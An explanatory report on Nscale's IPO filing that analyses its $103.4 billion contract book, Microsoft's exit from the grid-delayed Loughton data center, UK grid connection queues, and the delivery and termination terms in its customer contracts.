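# Nscale's $103.4 billion in contracts and the risk of delivering powered data centers after Microsoft left Loughton

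## What is Nscale, and what does its $103.4 billion figure count?

Nscale is a London company that builds data centers and rents out the AI chips inside them. On September 18, 2026, it filed to sell shares on the New York Stock Exchange, and in the filing it valued its signed customer contracts at $103.4 billion. Its 2025 revenue was $33.0 million. Nearly all of the $103.4 billion depends on computing capacity that Nscale has yet to switch on. In October 2026, news outlets reported that Microsoft, one of its two largest customers, had left a planned Nscale site at Loughton, Essex, where grid power may not arrive until the 2030s. How much of the total becomes revenue depends on whether Nscale can finance, build and power its sites.

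### From crypto mining to AI chips

Nscale grew out of Arkon Energy, a cryptocurrency miner in Melbourne. Crypto miners run warehouses of computers around the clock to earn digital coins. As with AI data centers, much of the work is finding cheap electricity and keeping hot machines running. Arkon spun the business out in 2024, according to The Week's *Nscale’s $35bn IPO* (2026), and *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026) dates the Nscale name to May of that year. Since a reorganization in May 2026, Arkon has belonged to Nscale Limited, the company that plans to sell shares. The founder and chief executive, Josh Payne, is 32 and once worked in coal mining. Sheryl Sandberg, Meta's former chief operating officer, and Nick Clegg, a former UK deputy prime minister, joined the board in March 2026. Investors valued the company at $14.6 billion that month.

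Nscale sells time on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips first designed for drawing images. A GPU does many simple calculations at once, as training and running an AI model requires. Nvidia makes the GPUs that Nscale rents out and is also an Nscale shareholder.

The industry calls companies like Nscale "neoclouds". They mainly rent out AI chips, in data centers they build or lease, while the big general cloud providers, or hyperscalers, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, rent out all kinds of computing. The Reuters reporters Wang and Vinn name CoreWeave, which listed in March 2025, as a similar company, and say this business model is growing because demand for AI computing exceeds what hyperscalers can supply. That would help explain why Microsoft, itself a hyperscaler, rents from Nscale.

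According to the research firm Sacra, some customers pay for dedicated GPU machines or whole clusters, and others pay per token, the small unit of text that language models read and write. The largest contracts in the $103.4 billion are for dedicated capacity over several years. The Next Web's *Nscale wants a $51bn US IPO* reports that Nscale justifies a high share price by arguing that it owns every layer of the business, from the power supply to the chips, and that it recently agreed to buy the software firm Anyscale for about $1.65 billion to add the top layer.

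Data-center companies state the size of a site in units of electrical power, because power limits how many chips a site can run. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW. At the time of the filing Nscale had five data centers running, in Ireland, Norway and Portugal, four of them in buildings that it shares with other companies, as Deutscher (2026), in *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal*, reported. They held about 25,000 GPUs and, according to ServerNews' *Nscale ввела в эксплуатацию два ЦОД и 25 тыс. ИИ-ускорителей* (2026), had a combined capacity of 55 MW. Nscale's contracts, including those for the running sites, cover 461,000 GPUs and 1.37 GW. (Deutscher wrote of "another" 461,000 GPUs, but that number already includes the running ones.)

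Nscale also advertises 10 GW of power that it thinks it could develop at sites it owns or controls and through power purchase agreements. The $103.4 billion relates to the 1.37 GW.

### The prospectus

A company must file a registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it can first sell shares to the American public in an initial public offering (IPO). Nscale used a Form S-1, which consists mainly of a prospectus describing the company's business, accounts and risks to potential investors. It sent the SEC a confidential draft on February 17, 2026, followed by three revised drafts, before making the document public in September.

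That version was preliminary and left blank the number of shares, the price range and the proceeds. Nscale filed an amended prospectus on November 12 that still left the price range and share count blank, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Estimates Revenue at 14 Times Year-Earlier Level in IPO Filing* (2026).

The prospectus contains audited accounts for 2024 and 2025 and interim results up to June 30, 2026. The $103.4 billion is Nscale's own count of its order book as of August 31, after the period covered by either set of accounts. The later date matters because the largest contract in the total was only days old.

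### What the total adds up

Total contract value (TCV) is the amount customers would pay over the full life of their signed contracts if both sides carried them out completely. Nscale divides it into active TCV, for capacity already in service, and contracted TCV, for signed deals whose capacity is not yet in service. As of August 31, the two together came to $103.4 billion, of which about $2.6 billion was active, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Filing Puts $103.4 Billion in Active and Contracted TCV* (2026). The remaining $100.8 billion, or 97.5% of the total, was for capacity not yet in service.

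The 25,000 running GPUs were 5.4% of the 461,000, and the 55 MW were 4% of the 1.37 GW. Both shares are small, but larger than the 2.5% share of the dollars. One likely reason is that the running chips are older. Most of them use Nvidia's Blackwell design, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Channel Insider's *Nscale Seeks $3.5B in Pre-IPO Funding With Nvidia in Talks*, while Nscale has contracted for about 194,000 of the newer Rubin generation.

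Total contract value (TCV) can be much larger than the other figures because a multi-year deal counts in full on the day both sides sign, which may be years before any chips are switched on. For example, if a customer agrees to pay $100 million a year for six years, starting when a new data center opens two years from now, TCV rises by $600 million at signing.

- TCV goes up by $600 million on the day of signing. If the data center opens on time, the $600 million moves from contracted to active two years later.
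- Revenue is what a company records as it delivers the service. It stays at zero for two years and then runs at $100 million a year.
- Cash keeps a timetable of its own. The customer might pay a deposit early or might pay month by month, and in the meantime the supplier has to pay for the building and the chips.

TCV also excludes costs. If the supplier spent $650 million to serve this customer, it would lose money on the deal, but the contract would still add $600 million to its TCV.

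Remaining performance obligations (RPO) are a stricter accounting measure of future business. RPO counts revenue from existing customer contracts that a company has not yet recorded because it has not yet delivered the service. If the customer in the imaginary contract had firmly committed to the whole sum, RPO would also start at $600 million. It would then fall by $100 million with each year of service, whereas a lifetime TCV would stay at $600 million until the contract ended.

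RPO can also be smaller from the first day. Accounting rules exclude extra capacity that a customer may order but has not committed to, and years that a customer could cancel without a real penalty. They also limit how much of any payment that depends on uncertain events can be counted. If a GPU rental counts as a lease, as some do, different rules apply and its payments do not enter RPO at all. These rules could matter for Nscale, whose agreements with Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, are worth "up to" $44.6 billion. That figure is a maximum, and how much of it Anthropic has to pay depends on the terms of the agreements.

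RPO would still not show whether Nscale will deliver, however. Either measure can include the full value of a firm contract for an unbuilt data center, with no deduction for the chance that it opens late.

### How it grew from $38 billion

At the end of 2025, Nscale had $38.0 billion of active and contracted total contract value (TCV), of which $0.5 billion was active. In early August 2026, it was showing investors a figure of about $51 billion, which SiliconANGLE, citing Bloomberg's sources, described as the value of its data-center contracts with customers. By August 31, the total had roughly doubled to $103.4 billion. *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* (Dina, 2026) reports that the total was $105.8 billion in the amended prospectus of November 12, with $6.4 billion active.

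| Date | Active TCV | Active and contracted TCV | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2025 | $0.5 billion | $38.0 billion | 1.3% |
| Early August 2026 | – | about $51 billion | – |
| August 31, 2026 | $2.6 billion | $103.4 billion | 2.5% |
| November 12, 2026 | $6.4 billion | $105.8 billion | 6.0% |

Anthropic's $44.6 billion contract, signed in late August, accounts for about 85% of that month's $52.4 billion increase, if the earlier $51 billion total was counted the same way. Other AI developers also signed, including Figure AI, a maker of humanoid robots, which committed to renting up to 100,000 GPUs the day before Nscale announced the Anthropic contract. Nscale is taking a stake in Figure as part of the Figure deal.

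Nscale's contract value rose faster than the capacity it covers. In August The Next Web counted nearly 289,000 active or contracted GPUs and 831 MW. It called the 831 MW Nscale's capacity "today", but only 55 MW was running at the end of the month, so most of it must have been under contract and not yet in service. By the September filing, the GPU count had risen about 60% and the power about 65%, while the contract value had slightly more than doubled. Contract value per megawatt therefore rose from about $61 million to about $75 million. The Anthropic contract, for about 460 MW, comes to $97 million per megawatt, so a delay at that site would hold up more contract value than a delay of the same size elsewhere.

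Between August 31 and November 12, active TCV grew by $3.8 billion and the total by only $2.4 billion, so the part still waiting for capacity shrank from $100.8 billion to $99.4 billion. That was still 94% of the total. Over that period, Nscale opened two more data centers and doubled its running GPUs to 50,000, ServerNews reported.

### The accounts so far

Nscale's revenue was $19.1 million in 2024 and $33.0 million in 2025. In the first half of 2026, revenue rose to $140.6 million from $10.4 million a year earlier, and the net loss was $1.02 billion. According to figures Rijo took from the filing, the direct cost of providing the service in that half-year was $189.6 million, which exceeded revenue even before depreciation of chips and buildings.

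In the November amendment, Nscale reported preliminary figures of $307.5 million in revenue and a $1.69 billion net loss for the first nine months of the year. Subtracting first-half revenue leaves about $167 million for the third quarter, up from a little over $100 million in the second. Nscale is growing very fast from a very small base, but the contract total is still about 3,100 times its 2025 revenue. Its results to date don't show how it would perform at the size the contracts require.

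### What it would come to in a year

Nscale's contracts have an average term of 5.7 years, according to documents that The Information reviewed and The Energy Mag's *Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO* summarized. Dividing $103.4 billion by 5.7 gives about $18.1 billion a year, which is easier to compare with a company's annual results.

According to The Next Web (2026), Nscale gave investors the same $18.1 billion as a yearly revenue figure, along with adjusted earnings of about $13.6 billion, and called both illustrative and not formal guidance. They are therefore not forecasts for any particular year. The same Energy Mag article, *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Touts...*, added that Nscale had not yet disclosed how much of the contract value depended on construction milestones, available capacity or other conditions.

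The division also assumes that every contract runs at the same time, but data centers open one after another. If some early contracts end before the last sites start, revenue from the contracts would peak below $18.1 billion and be spread over more years.

Channel Insider identifies the $13.6 billion earnings figure as adjusted EBITDA, which means earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization. It therefore leaves out the interest on loans that pay for chips and buildings, and the depreciation that spreads their purchase price over the years they are used. These are among the largest costs for a company that borrows to buy GPUs. At its third-quarter pace, Nscale's revenue for a full year would be about $670 million, or about 3.7% of the $18.1 billion.

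## What happened at Loughton, and why could the site not get power?

These yearly figures all depend on the data centers opening. Nscale planned its first British data center at Loughton, on the north-eastern edge of London, and Microsoft was the site's only announced customer.

### From announcement to delay

Microsoft and Nscale announced the project in September 2025, when several US technology companies were promising investments in Britain around a state visit by President Trump. Computer Weekly reported that the government named Nscale in two press releases on September 16, one about Loughton and one about a separate project with OpenAI. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, called Loughton the "largest UK sovereign AI data centre", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026). The industry uses "sovereign" loosely, but it usually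 means that the computers are in the country and subject to its laws.

Nscale pledged £2 billion to build and open the site. Microsoft was to be the anchor tenant, a large first customer whose commitment makes it easier for a developer to borrow. Citing the BBC, Ingham (2026) reports in *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* that Microsoft had set aside part of a $30 billion UK investment program to fund the supercomputer.

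In October 2025 Nscale (2025) described a 50 MW facility, expandable to 90 MW, that would run Microsoft's Azure cloud services on Nvidia GB300 chips, a late version of the Blackwell design, from the first quarter of 2027. The order was for 23,040 chips, or 320 of Nvidia's standard 72-chip racks. Running at 90 MW all year, the site would use as much electricity as about 315,000 typical British homes, according to Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026).

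Under an earlier plan, the site would have opened in late 2026. Nscale said it moved the opening to early 2027 because it wanted the latest Nvidia processors, Eastern Eye reported in March 2026. By then the project faced opposition. Its 50 MW load was 50% larger than Nscale first proposed, and Loughton's council wanted proof that it would not raise residents' bills. The site was an old scaffolding warehouse that a scaffolding business was still using in March. That left about a year to turn it into a working data center, so construction might have run late even with a prompt grid connection.

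The grid delay became public on July 13, 2026, when The Telegraph reported that Nscale had planning permission but that its 90 MW connection would not be ready for a 2027 opening. Until then, Nscale had been counting on a supply by the end of 2026. In late September, Euronews and others reported that the site might have to wait until the 2030s. Within about ten weeks, the public estimate of the delay had grown from more than a year to at least three years.

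### Why did Microsoft leave?

On October 18 the Telegraph reported that Microsoft had pulled out. *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale’s UK data centre before IPO* (Dina, 2026) noted that the newspaper gave no reason. Microsoft did not comment. A day later it confirmed the exit to the news agency AFP. Its spokesperson said that "this decision relates to a single site" and that the company remained committed to its partnership with Nscale, but did not explain the decision.

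Several outlets' headlines attributed Microsoft's exit to power problems. Collins (2026), in *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center*, says the company left "over power supply concerns", and Patrizio (2026), in *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays*, makes the same link. Slashdot's *Microsoft Abandons UK AI Supercomputer As Grid Struggles to Keep Up* (2026) is more careful and gives the order of events without stating a cause. It says Microsoft reportedly left "after learning" that the site might lack sufficient grid power until the early to mid-2030s.

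The inference is reasonable. Microsoft had arranged for chips in early 2027 and faced a wait of years. By the early 2030s the GB300 would be an old design, and Nscale's newer contracts already include its successor, Rubin. Nscale also cited the grid when asked about the exit, saying "this unfortunate London-wide grid issue has no impact on our other contracts."

The power delay is the most likely reason Microsoft left Loughton, but Microsoft has not confirmed it. Nobody has published the date of Microsoft's decision, so it may have come before or after the press reported the 2030s date. Microsoft may also have had more than one reason. High electricity prices are a separate problem from late connections, and OpenAI cited energy costs as a reason when it withdrew earlier in 2026 from a British project with Nscale and Nvidia. If Nscale had promised a delivery date, missing it might also have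 given Microsoft a right to leave, which Microsoft may have wanted to use for other reasons.

Nscale said it remained committed to Loughton, was exploring other power sources for the site, and was looking at other places in the UK to expand. Its claim about its other contracts is believable in the narrow sense that a shortage of grid capacity around London cannot delay its work for Microsoft in Norway, Portugal or the United States. But those sites can have their own delays, and the Norwegian site was already running six months late.

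Nscale needs a way to power the Loughton site, but it has no announced customer there. That makes a private power supply harder to finance, because a lender will want to know who will rent the computers before it lends.

### How a large British site gets a grid connection

Electricity reaches a British data center through two networks. The transmission network carries power over long distances at high voltage, and National Grid owns the part of it in England and Wales. Large substations lower the voltage and pass the power to a distribution network, which serves homes and businesses in one region. UK Power Networks runs the distribution network in London and the east and south-east of England, including Loughton. A separate public body, the National Energy System Operator (NESO), balances supply and demand and plans the whole system.

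A developer who wants tens of megawatts goes through roughly these steps:

1. It applies to the regional distribution company, stating the location, the number of megawatts and the date by which it wants them. (The very largest sites apply for a direct connection to the transmission network.)
2. Engineers at the distribution company calculate whether its cables and substations can carry the extra load at the busiest hour of the year. If the load is large enough to strain the transmission network too, they have to bring in National Grid and NESO.
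3. The distribution company makes an offer, with a price, a list of the necessary works and an expected date. If the developer accepts, it takes a place in the queue and the network companies reserve capacity for it.
4. The network companies build the works. A cable to the site is usually the quick part. Reinforcement of the wider network, such as bigger transformers, new substations or new high-voltage lines, can take many years. It needs land, permits and equipment with long delivery times, and crews can switch off parts of a live network only for limited periods.
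5. The distribution company tests the connection and switches it on. The grid connection date is the date on which it expects to do this, and the date moves if the reinforcement runs late.

So a project can hold an agreed connection for years without being able to draw any power from it. This explains an apparent conflict in the July coverage. The Next Web's *Britain’s flagship AI data centre can’t get the power to switch on* said Nscale had won a 90 MW connection, while Sifted said the site was still waiting for one. Nscale seems to have had a connection agreement that was not yet supplying power.

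The queue matters because the network companies have to plan for everyone in it. For example, a substation that can deliver 300 MW, and whose existing customers use 240 MW at the winter peak, has 60 MW to spare. If an earlier applicant has reserved 40 MW, a newcomer asking for 90 MW can have only 20 MW until the substation is enlarged, even if the earlier applicant never builds anything. If that applicant drops out, the newcomer can have 60 MW, enough for a first phase of 50 MW but not for the full 90 MW.

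### The shortage around London

The July and September reports differ on who turned Nscale down. The Next Web attributed the delay to National Grid. InternetUA's *Запуск найбільшого ШІ-центру Британії відклали щонайменше до 2030 року* (2026), which summarizes Cawley's *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay* (2026), says the later date came from UK Power Networks. Both accounts could be right, because UK Power Networks would deal with Nscale and tell it the date, while the date could depend on works on National Grid's side.

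Nscale's phrase "London-wide grid issue" fits that reading, because a local cabling fault would not affect all of London. Nscale did not name the substations or lines that need work. Adding load in London is generally hard because power comes in through a limited number of high-voltage substations, and new ones need scarce land or long cable tunnels. In 2022, housing developers in parts of west London learned that new connections might take until 2035, partly because data centers had already reserved much of the spare capacity.

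Demand from data centers has since grown faster than any network company could add equipment. Ingham cites figures from Ofgem, the energy regulator, showing that accepted offers to connect large electricity users rose from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025. Data centers accounted for at least 80 GW of that total. In June 2026 Ofgem counted 315 data centers in the queue for a total of 73 GW. The whole country's peak demand is about 45 GW.

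Most of that capacity will never be built. A developer can apply at several sites for one data center, or hold a place in the queue hoping to sell the site. Real projects then wait behind speculative ones, and network companies cannot easily tell which upgrades they will need. In August 2026 Ofgem warned that new data center projects risked holding up investment in the grid (Koopman, 2026, *Ofgem warns on grid squeeze after Heathrow data centre approved*).

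### What changes to the queue could do

Britain used to connect projects to the grid roughly in the order they applied. In 2025 NESO began to prioritize projects that are ready to build, although the first round of the reform dealt mainly with power stations and batteries. The government has since proposed giving priority to strategically important electricity users, including data centers, and removing speculative projects from the queue.

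In July 2026, Ofgem proposed a financial test for large data centers. Developers would pay a deposit of £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt when they accepted a connection offer. They would get it back once the site was connected and lose it if they left the queue early. For a 90 MW site like Loughton, the deposit would be between £21 million and £64 million, or about 1% to 3% of the £2 billion that Nscale pledged. A company with a serious project could raise that sum, but one holding places for ten such sites would need £210 million to £640 million.

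Loughton might gain from rules of this kind, since it has land and planning permission, but the gain depends on where the speculative projects are. A developer who gives up a reservation in Scotland frees no capacity at the substations that feed Essex. If the existing equipment is full, Nscale would still have to wait for new equipment, even in a shorter queue. Ofgem's consultation closed on September 16, about a month before the news of Microsoft's exit, too late for the proposed fee to have removed competing projects in time for a 2027 opening.

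The government has also let some data centers apply for planning permission through the national system for major infrastructure, which can bypass parts of the local process. Loughton already had its permission, so this would not have helped.

### Could the site make its own power?

Data Centre Review's *Nscale's £2bn Essex data centre hit by grid delays* (2026) explained that once the grid date slipped, Nscale could either postpone the project or use another source of electricity until the grid connection was ready. Postponing was simpler, but it could bring financial penalties if Nscale had promised customers capacity by a certain date.

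Nscale reportedly looked for temporary power while it waited for a grid connection, and held talks with Bloom Energy, a Californian company that makes solid oxide fuel cells. These turn natural gas into electricity through a high-temperature chemical reaction, without burning it. A developer can install them in blocks on its own land, which is usually much faster than waiting for a new high-voltage line. Bloom declined to comment on the talks, according to The Energy Mag's *Nscale’s £2 Billion UK AI Data Center Reportedly Faces Grid Delay*. By the summer of 2026, more than 100 British projects were also considering gas-fired generation.

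The idea is technically sound, because fuel cells or gas engines can supply a 50 MW load. The site would need spare units for breakdowns, permission to run the equipment next to a town, and a large enough gas connection, which can also involve a wait. Supplying 50 MW around the clock takes 438 GWh of electricity a year. Generating that from gas in fuel cells would emit very roughly 150,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which would be awkward for a government that wants a mostly clean grid by 2030 and for a customer with climate targets.

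In July fuel cells looked like a stopgap to be used "pending" the grid connection, as BTW Media put it. If the site isn't connected until the early 2030s, they would be the main supply. Nscale's contracts run for 5.7 years on average, so a contract of that length starting in early 2027 would end in late 2032. The customer might spend nearly the whole term on gas power, and Nscale would then have to recover the cost of the generating equipment from that one contract or find another use for it afterwards.

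Nscale had not announced an on-site power supply by the time Microsoft left. Three months after the first reports of the Bloom talks, it was still "exploring alternative power sources". On-site generation could fill the gap at Loughton, but only if a customer were willing to pay for it and accept the emissions.

### Was Loughton in the $103.4 billion?

Public accounts of the prospectus do not make clear whether the $103.4 billion included Loughton. Nscale counted that total on August 31, about seven weeks before the news of Microsoft's exit, so it could have included a signed contract for the site.

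There is some evidence that the Loughton deal was counted in Nscale's contract value. AFP described it as an agreement to lease computing capacity, which is the kind of deal that contract value measures. A person familiar with the matter also told AFP that Loughton was a small portion of Microsoft's agreements with Nscale, which would make it at least one of them.

Other evidence points the opposite way, or at least leaves room for doubt. Nscale's October 2025 release referred to Loughton as "plans" that the two companies had announced. Computer Weekly reported that the contract announced in that release, for about 200,000 GB300 chips in Europe and the United States, was in addition to the Loughton deal. Nscale might have had a firm contract for the larger order but only a looser agreement for Loughton. It also knew of the grid delay by July and could have left the site out of its count.

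If Loughton was included, the simplest way to roughly estimate its value is to give it the same share of the money as it has of the chips or the power.

| Method | Loughton's part | Rough value |
|---|---|---|
| By chips | 23,040 of 461,000 (5.0%) | $5.2 billion |
| By power | 50 of 1,370 MW (3.6%) | $3.8 billion |
| By power, leaving out Anthropic | 50 of 910 MW (5.5%) | $3.2 billion |

These are rough calculations, not figures from Nscale. The results differ because chips and megawatts have no standard price. Loughton would have used about 2.2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, compared with an average of 3.0 kilowatts across all of Nscale's contracts. The average is probably higher partly because those contracts include many Rubin chips, which draw more power and do more work than the GB300. Customers normally pay more for faster chips, so the estimate based on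 the number of chips is likely too high for Loughton.

Contract value per megawatt also varies. Anthropic's agreements are worth about $97 million per megawatt and the rest about $65 million, so excluding Anthropic lowers the estimate. For the same equipment, a contract is worth more if it runs longer or includes software and support.

Who buys the chips could affect the contract's value more than any of these factors. The BBC understood that Microsoft would fund the Loughton supercomputer. If that meant Microsoft would buy the 23,040 chips and Nscale would provide only the building, power and cooling, the contract would be worth a fraction of the amounts in the table. If Nscale bought the chips and rented them out, as it usually does, a value of $3 billion to $5 billion is plausible. That would be 7% to 12% of the roughly $44 billion in agreements Nscale has with Microsoft, which fits the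 description of a "small portion".

The $2.4 billion rise in the total between August 31 and November 12 does not show whether Nscale removed Loughton. If the August total included, say, $4 billion for Loughton and Nscale removed it, other contracts would have had to add $6.4 billion, which is possible given how quickly Nscale was signing deals. Loughton may also never have been in the total, or Nscale may have moved the capacity it promised Microsoft there to another site.

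## How does a contract turn into revenue, and when can the customer leave?

Microsoft left Loughton before the site had earned Nscale anything. Whether other customers could do the same depends on when their contracts require them to start paying and which failures by Nscale allow them to leave.

### From signature to payment

A deal often starts with a letter of intent, in which two parties say they intend to reach an agreement but usually don't commit to completing it. Microsoft signed one in March 2026 for Nscale's Monarch campus in West Virginia and dropped out in the summer, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain’s Nscale*. Anthropic then signed contracts for space there, which are included in the $103.4 billion.

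The computing capacity in a large contract comes into service in blocks, or tranches. The Energy Mag's *Nscale Secures $3 Billion Debt Package for US AI Data Centers* reported that Nscale planned to install about 104,000 GB300 chips for Microsoft in Ward County, Texas, in phases starting in the third quarter of 2026. Each block must go through the same stages, and the customer normally pays nothing for it, apart from any deposit, until the end of the last stage.

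The site first needs power, and Loughton stalled at this step. If a grid connection is late, the developer bears most of the loss, because network companies rarely compensate developers for business lost during the wait. A developer that builds its own power plant avoids the grid queue but takes on the risk that the plant will be finished late.

The building, with its cooling and backup equipment, usually goes up while the power works are under way. A contractor who finishes late may owe Nscale damages, but construction contracts usually cap these at a fraction of the contractor's price, so they would cover far less than the rent Nscale would lose. At some sites Nscale also depends on another company's building. It leases the Ward County campus from a bitcoin miner and describes its site in Madison, North Carolina, as partner-operated. If the landlord or partner is late, Nscale can break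 a promise to its own customer.

The chips come next and are the most expensive part. The full West Virginia campus and its power plant would cost about $71 billion, including $47 billion for chips, according to planning documents. Delivery has to match construction, because chips that arrive early go out of date in storage after Nscale has paid for them, while a late delivery leaves the building empty. Nvidia's stake in Nscale gives limited protection against delays. As Dina noted, Nscale wrote in its prospectus that Nvidia has no obligation to give it priority when allocating chips.

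Nscale can limit the cost of bad timing by borrowing in stages. Under a delayed draw term loan, lenders commit to a maximum sum and the borrower takes the money as it needs it. Nscale (2026) announced two such loans on August 31, one of up to $1.85 billion for the Texas site and one of up to $1.2 billion for the North Carolina site, mainly to pay for chips and related equipment. If a building runs late and Nscale has not yet drawn the money for its chips, it does not owe full interest on that money, though lenders often charge a smaller fee on the undrawn amount.

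Once the chips are installed, engineers run them at full load to find overheating, bad cables and faulty processors. These tests can take weeks in a large cluster. When thousands of GPUs train one AI model, a single failed chip or network link can stop the whole job. Nscale pays for the lost time, although the manufacturers' warranties should cover many of the broken parts.

The customer then checks the block against the agreed tests and accepts it. This step gives the customer some control over when its payments begin, so a customer that no longer needs the capacity has a reason to be strict. Suppliers usually try to prevent unjustified delays by agreeing on measurable tests and a deadline, after which the block counts as accepted unless the customer has reported a real defect.

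Once the customer accepts the block, the paid term begins and Nscale starts earning revenue from it, but Nscale must keep the machines running. A promise of 99.5% availability, for example, would allow only 3.6 hours of outage in a 30-day month. Customers commonly pay less for a month in which the supplier misses its target, and they may be able to leave if the failures continue.

### What take-or-pay protects

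Under a take-or-pay contract, the customer pays for the capacity the supplier makes available, whether or not the customer uses it. Gas producers have long relied on such contracts because banks would not lend for a pipeline if the buyer could stop buying. Nscale makes a similar case in its prospectus, saying that its take-or-pay contracts give customers predictable fixed prices and give Nscale cash flows over many years, according to EconoTimes.

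Under a take-or-pay contract, a customer renting 10,000 GPUs at a fixed $2.50 an hour each would owe $219 million a year, even if it needed only 6,000 of them. But if Nscale delivered only 6,000, the customer would owe at most $131 million, and if Nscale delivered none, it would owe nothing. Take-or-pay therefore protects Nscale against a drop in the customer's demand, as long as the customer can pay, but not against a site having no power. In November, 94% of Nscale's contract value was for capacity not yet in service.

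A delay can also weaken the protection that take-or-pay gives Nscale against falling demand. If the market price in this example dropped to $1.50 an hour, the customer could save about $88 million a year by renting elsewhere, but take-or-pay would normally stop it from leaving to do so. If Nscale had missed a deadline that gave the customer a right to terminate, the customer could leave, or use the threat of leaving to get a lower price. If market prices had risen instead, the customer would probably prefer to wait for the cheap capacity it had already secured. A missed deadline is therefore most dangerous to Nscale when GPU prices are falling, which is also when it would have the most trouble finding another customer.

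### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic's maximum of $44.6 billion comes from four contracts, according to EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Reports Anthropic, Nscale Talks on Second Computing Deal* (2026). The contracts run for six years and cover about 460 MW in the first of three buildings at the Monarch campus. Nscale plans to bring Nvidia's Rubin chips online there from late 2027.

Nscale's revenue from these contracts depends on whether it delivers the capacity and keeps it available. Under one of the four, the term for each block of capacity begins only when Anthropic accepts that block. This way, Anthropic doesn't pay for months in which it has no working chips, and Nscale still gets the full paid term if a block is late. Press accounts of the prospectus do not cover when the term begins under the other three.

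Anthropic can also terminate its agreement if Nscale fails to obtain financing or does not bring the project into service on time, according to *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年 446亿美元Anthropic合同交付面临融资考验* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (东方财富网). 李, in *AI数据中心“新贵”Nscale IPO*, adds that the agreement contains specific milestones and strict standards for continuous supply, and that missing them could also lead to termination. Anthropic might therefore be able to leave even a finished data center if it breaks down too often.

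The financing condition could let Anthropic leave before any work is late. Nscale has to raise at least $30 billion for the site, and it had no binding commitments for that money when it filed the prospectus. Lenders will want to know that Anthropic is going to pay, but Anthropic can leave if they don't lend. A guarantee from a stronger company could solve this problem. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Considers Billions in Credit Backing for Nscale’s Anthropic Center* (2026) reported that at the end of October Nvidia was considering potentially billions of dollars in credit backing for the site. Such backing would typically mean that Nvidia covers some of the payments if Nscale cannot, which would move part of the lenders' risk to Nvidia but do much less about the risk of late construction.

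Anthropic may have good reasons not to use its right to terminate. It signed for computing power with several suppliers in 2026, and by October it was in talks with Nscale about a second deal. A customer that is short of chips may gain little by canceling a site six months from completion if every other supplier would take longer. It could still use its right to terminate to ask for a discount.

### The terms that remain unknown

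Microsoft's agreements with Nscale are worth about $43.8 billion, nearly as much as Anthropic's, but much less is public about how they work.

| Term | Anthropic | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Length | six years | several agreements, running to 2033 |
| Start of the paid term | on acceptance of each block, in one of four contracts | not reported |
| Grounds for termination | no financing, missed milestones or late service, unreliable supply | not reported |
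| Exact deadlines and grace periods | not reported | not reported |
| Payments by Nscale for late delivery | not reported | not reported |
| Prepayments by the customer | not reported | not reported |

The missing details could greatly change the risk. A grace period is extra time after a deadline during which the customer cannot yet terminate. A six-month delay would be expensive but survivable if the grace period were nine months, whereas it could end the contract if the period were 30 days. Payments for late delivery would add to Nscale's costs while the site has no income, and a prepayment would reduce how much Nscale has to borrow.

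Microsoft's contracts with two similar companies give some idea of what it might have agreed with Nscale, though Nscale's terms may be quite different. Nebius, a Dutch neocloud, disclosed in September 2025 that Microsoft could terminate a block of capacity if Nebius missed the delivery date and could not provide an alternative. IREN, an Australian data-center company, said two months later that Microsoft would prepay 20% of a $9.7 billion contract. If Anthropic had agreed to prepay the same share, Nscale would receive about $8.9 billion toward the West Virginia site, though it might have to return the money if Anthropic left.

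Some contract terms may stay private. SEC rules let companies black out parts of the contracts they file if those parts are not material to investors and the company treats them as confidential. Customers can also disclose terms. Resvoll (2026) reported in *Anthropic letter på sløret om Nscale-avtale* that Anthropic's prospectus, published in October, describes extensive commitments to Nscale.

### What a six-month delay would cost

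A six-month delay is realistic for Nscale. Its data center at Glomfjord, Norway, was six months behind schedule on October 16, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale’s Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips* (2026).

Spread evenly over six years, the Anthropic agreements would bring in up to $7.4 billion a year. If all 460 MW were due on January 1, 2028, but started on July 1, Nscale would receive nothing from the site in those six months instead of the expected $3.7 billion or so. In practice the blocks would start at different times, and if only a quarter of the capacity were six months late, the shortfall over that period would be about $0.9 billion.

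Meanwhile Nscale would have to pay its lenders. If it had already borrowed $20 billion at 9% interest (both numbers are assumptions), six months of interest would be $0.9 billion. That is almost three times Nscale's total revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so Nscale could not cover the interest from its current business. If it had drawn only half the loan, the interest would be $0.45 billion.

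If Nscale had already bought the chips, they would lose value too. At the cost per megawatt in the planning documents, the chips for 460 MW would cost about $16 billion. If their useful life is six years, they would lose about $1.3 billion in value while sitting idle for six months.

Whether the $3.7 billion is late or lost depends on how the contract ends.

| What happens | Revenue from Anthropic | Effect of the delay |
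|---|---|---|
| The site opens on time | $44.6 billion | none |
| It opens six months late, and the six years start on acceptance | $44.6 billion | $3.7 billion arrives after the planned end date |
| It opens six months late, but the end date stays fixed | $40.9 billion | $3.7 billion is lost |
| Anthropic terminates before the site opens | none | $44.6 billion is lost, unless Nscale finds another customer |

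In the second case, Nscale's TCV wouldn't change, although the delay would have cost it $0.9 billion in interest. The contract total is therefore a poor warning of delays, which investors would first see in missed revenue and rising debt. The third case could matter for Microsoft, whose agreements run to 2033. If that is a fixed end date, rather than when the last term should finish, each late month reduces what Nscale can earn.

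CoreWeave had a delay of the milder kind in November 2025. It cut its revenue forecast for the year because an outside developer was late with a data center, but said the customer had agreed to a new delivery schedule and a later end date, which preserved the contract's full value.

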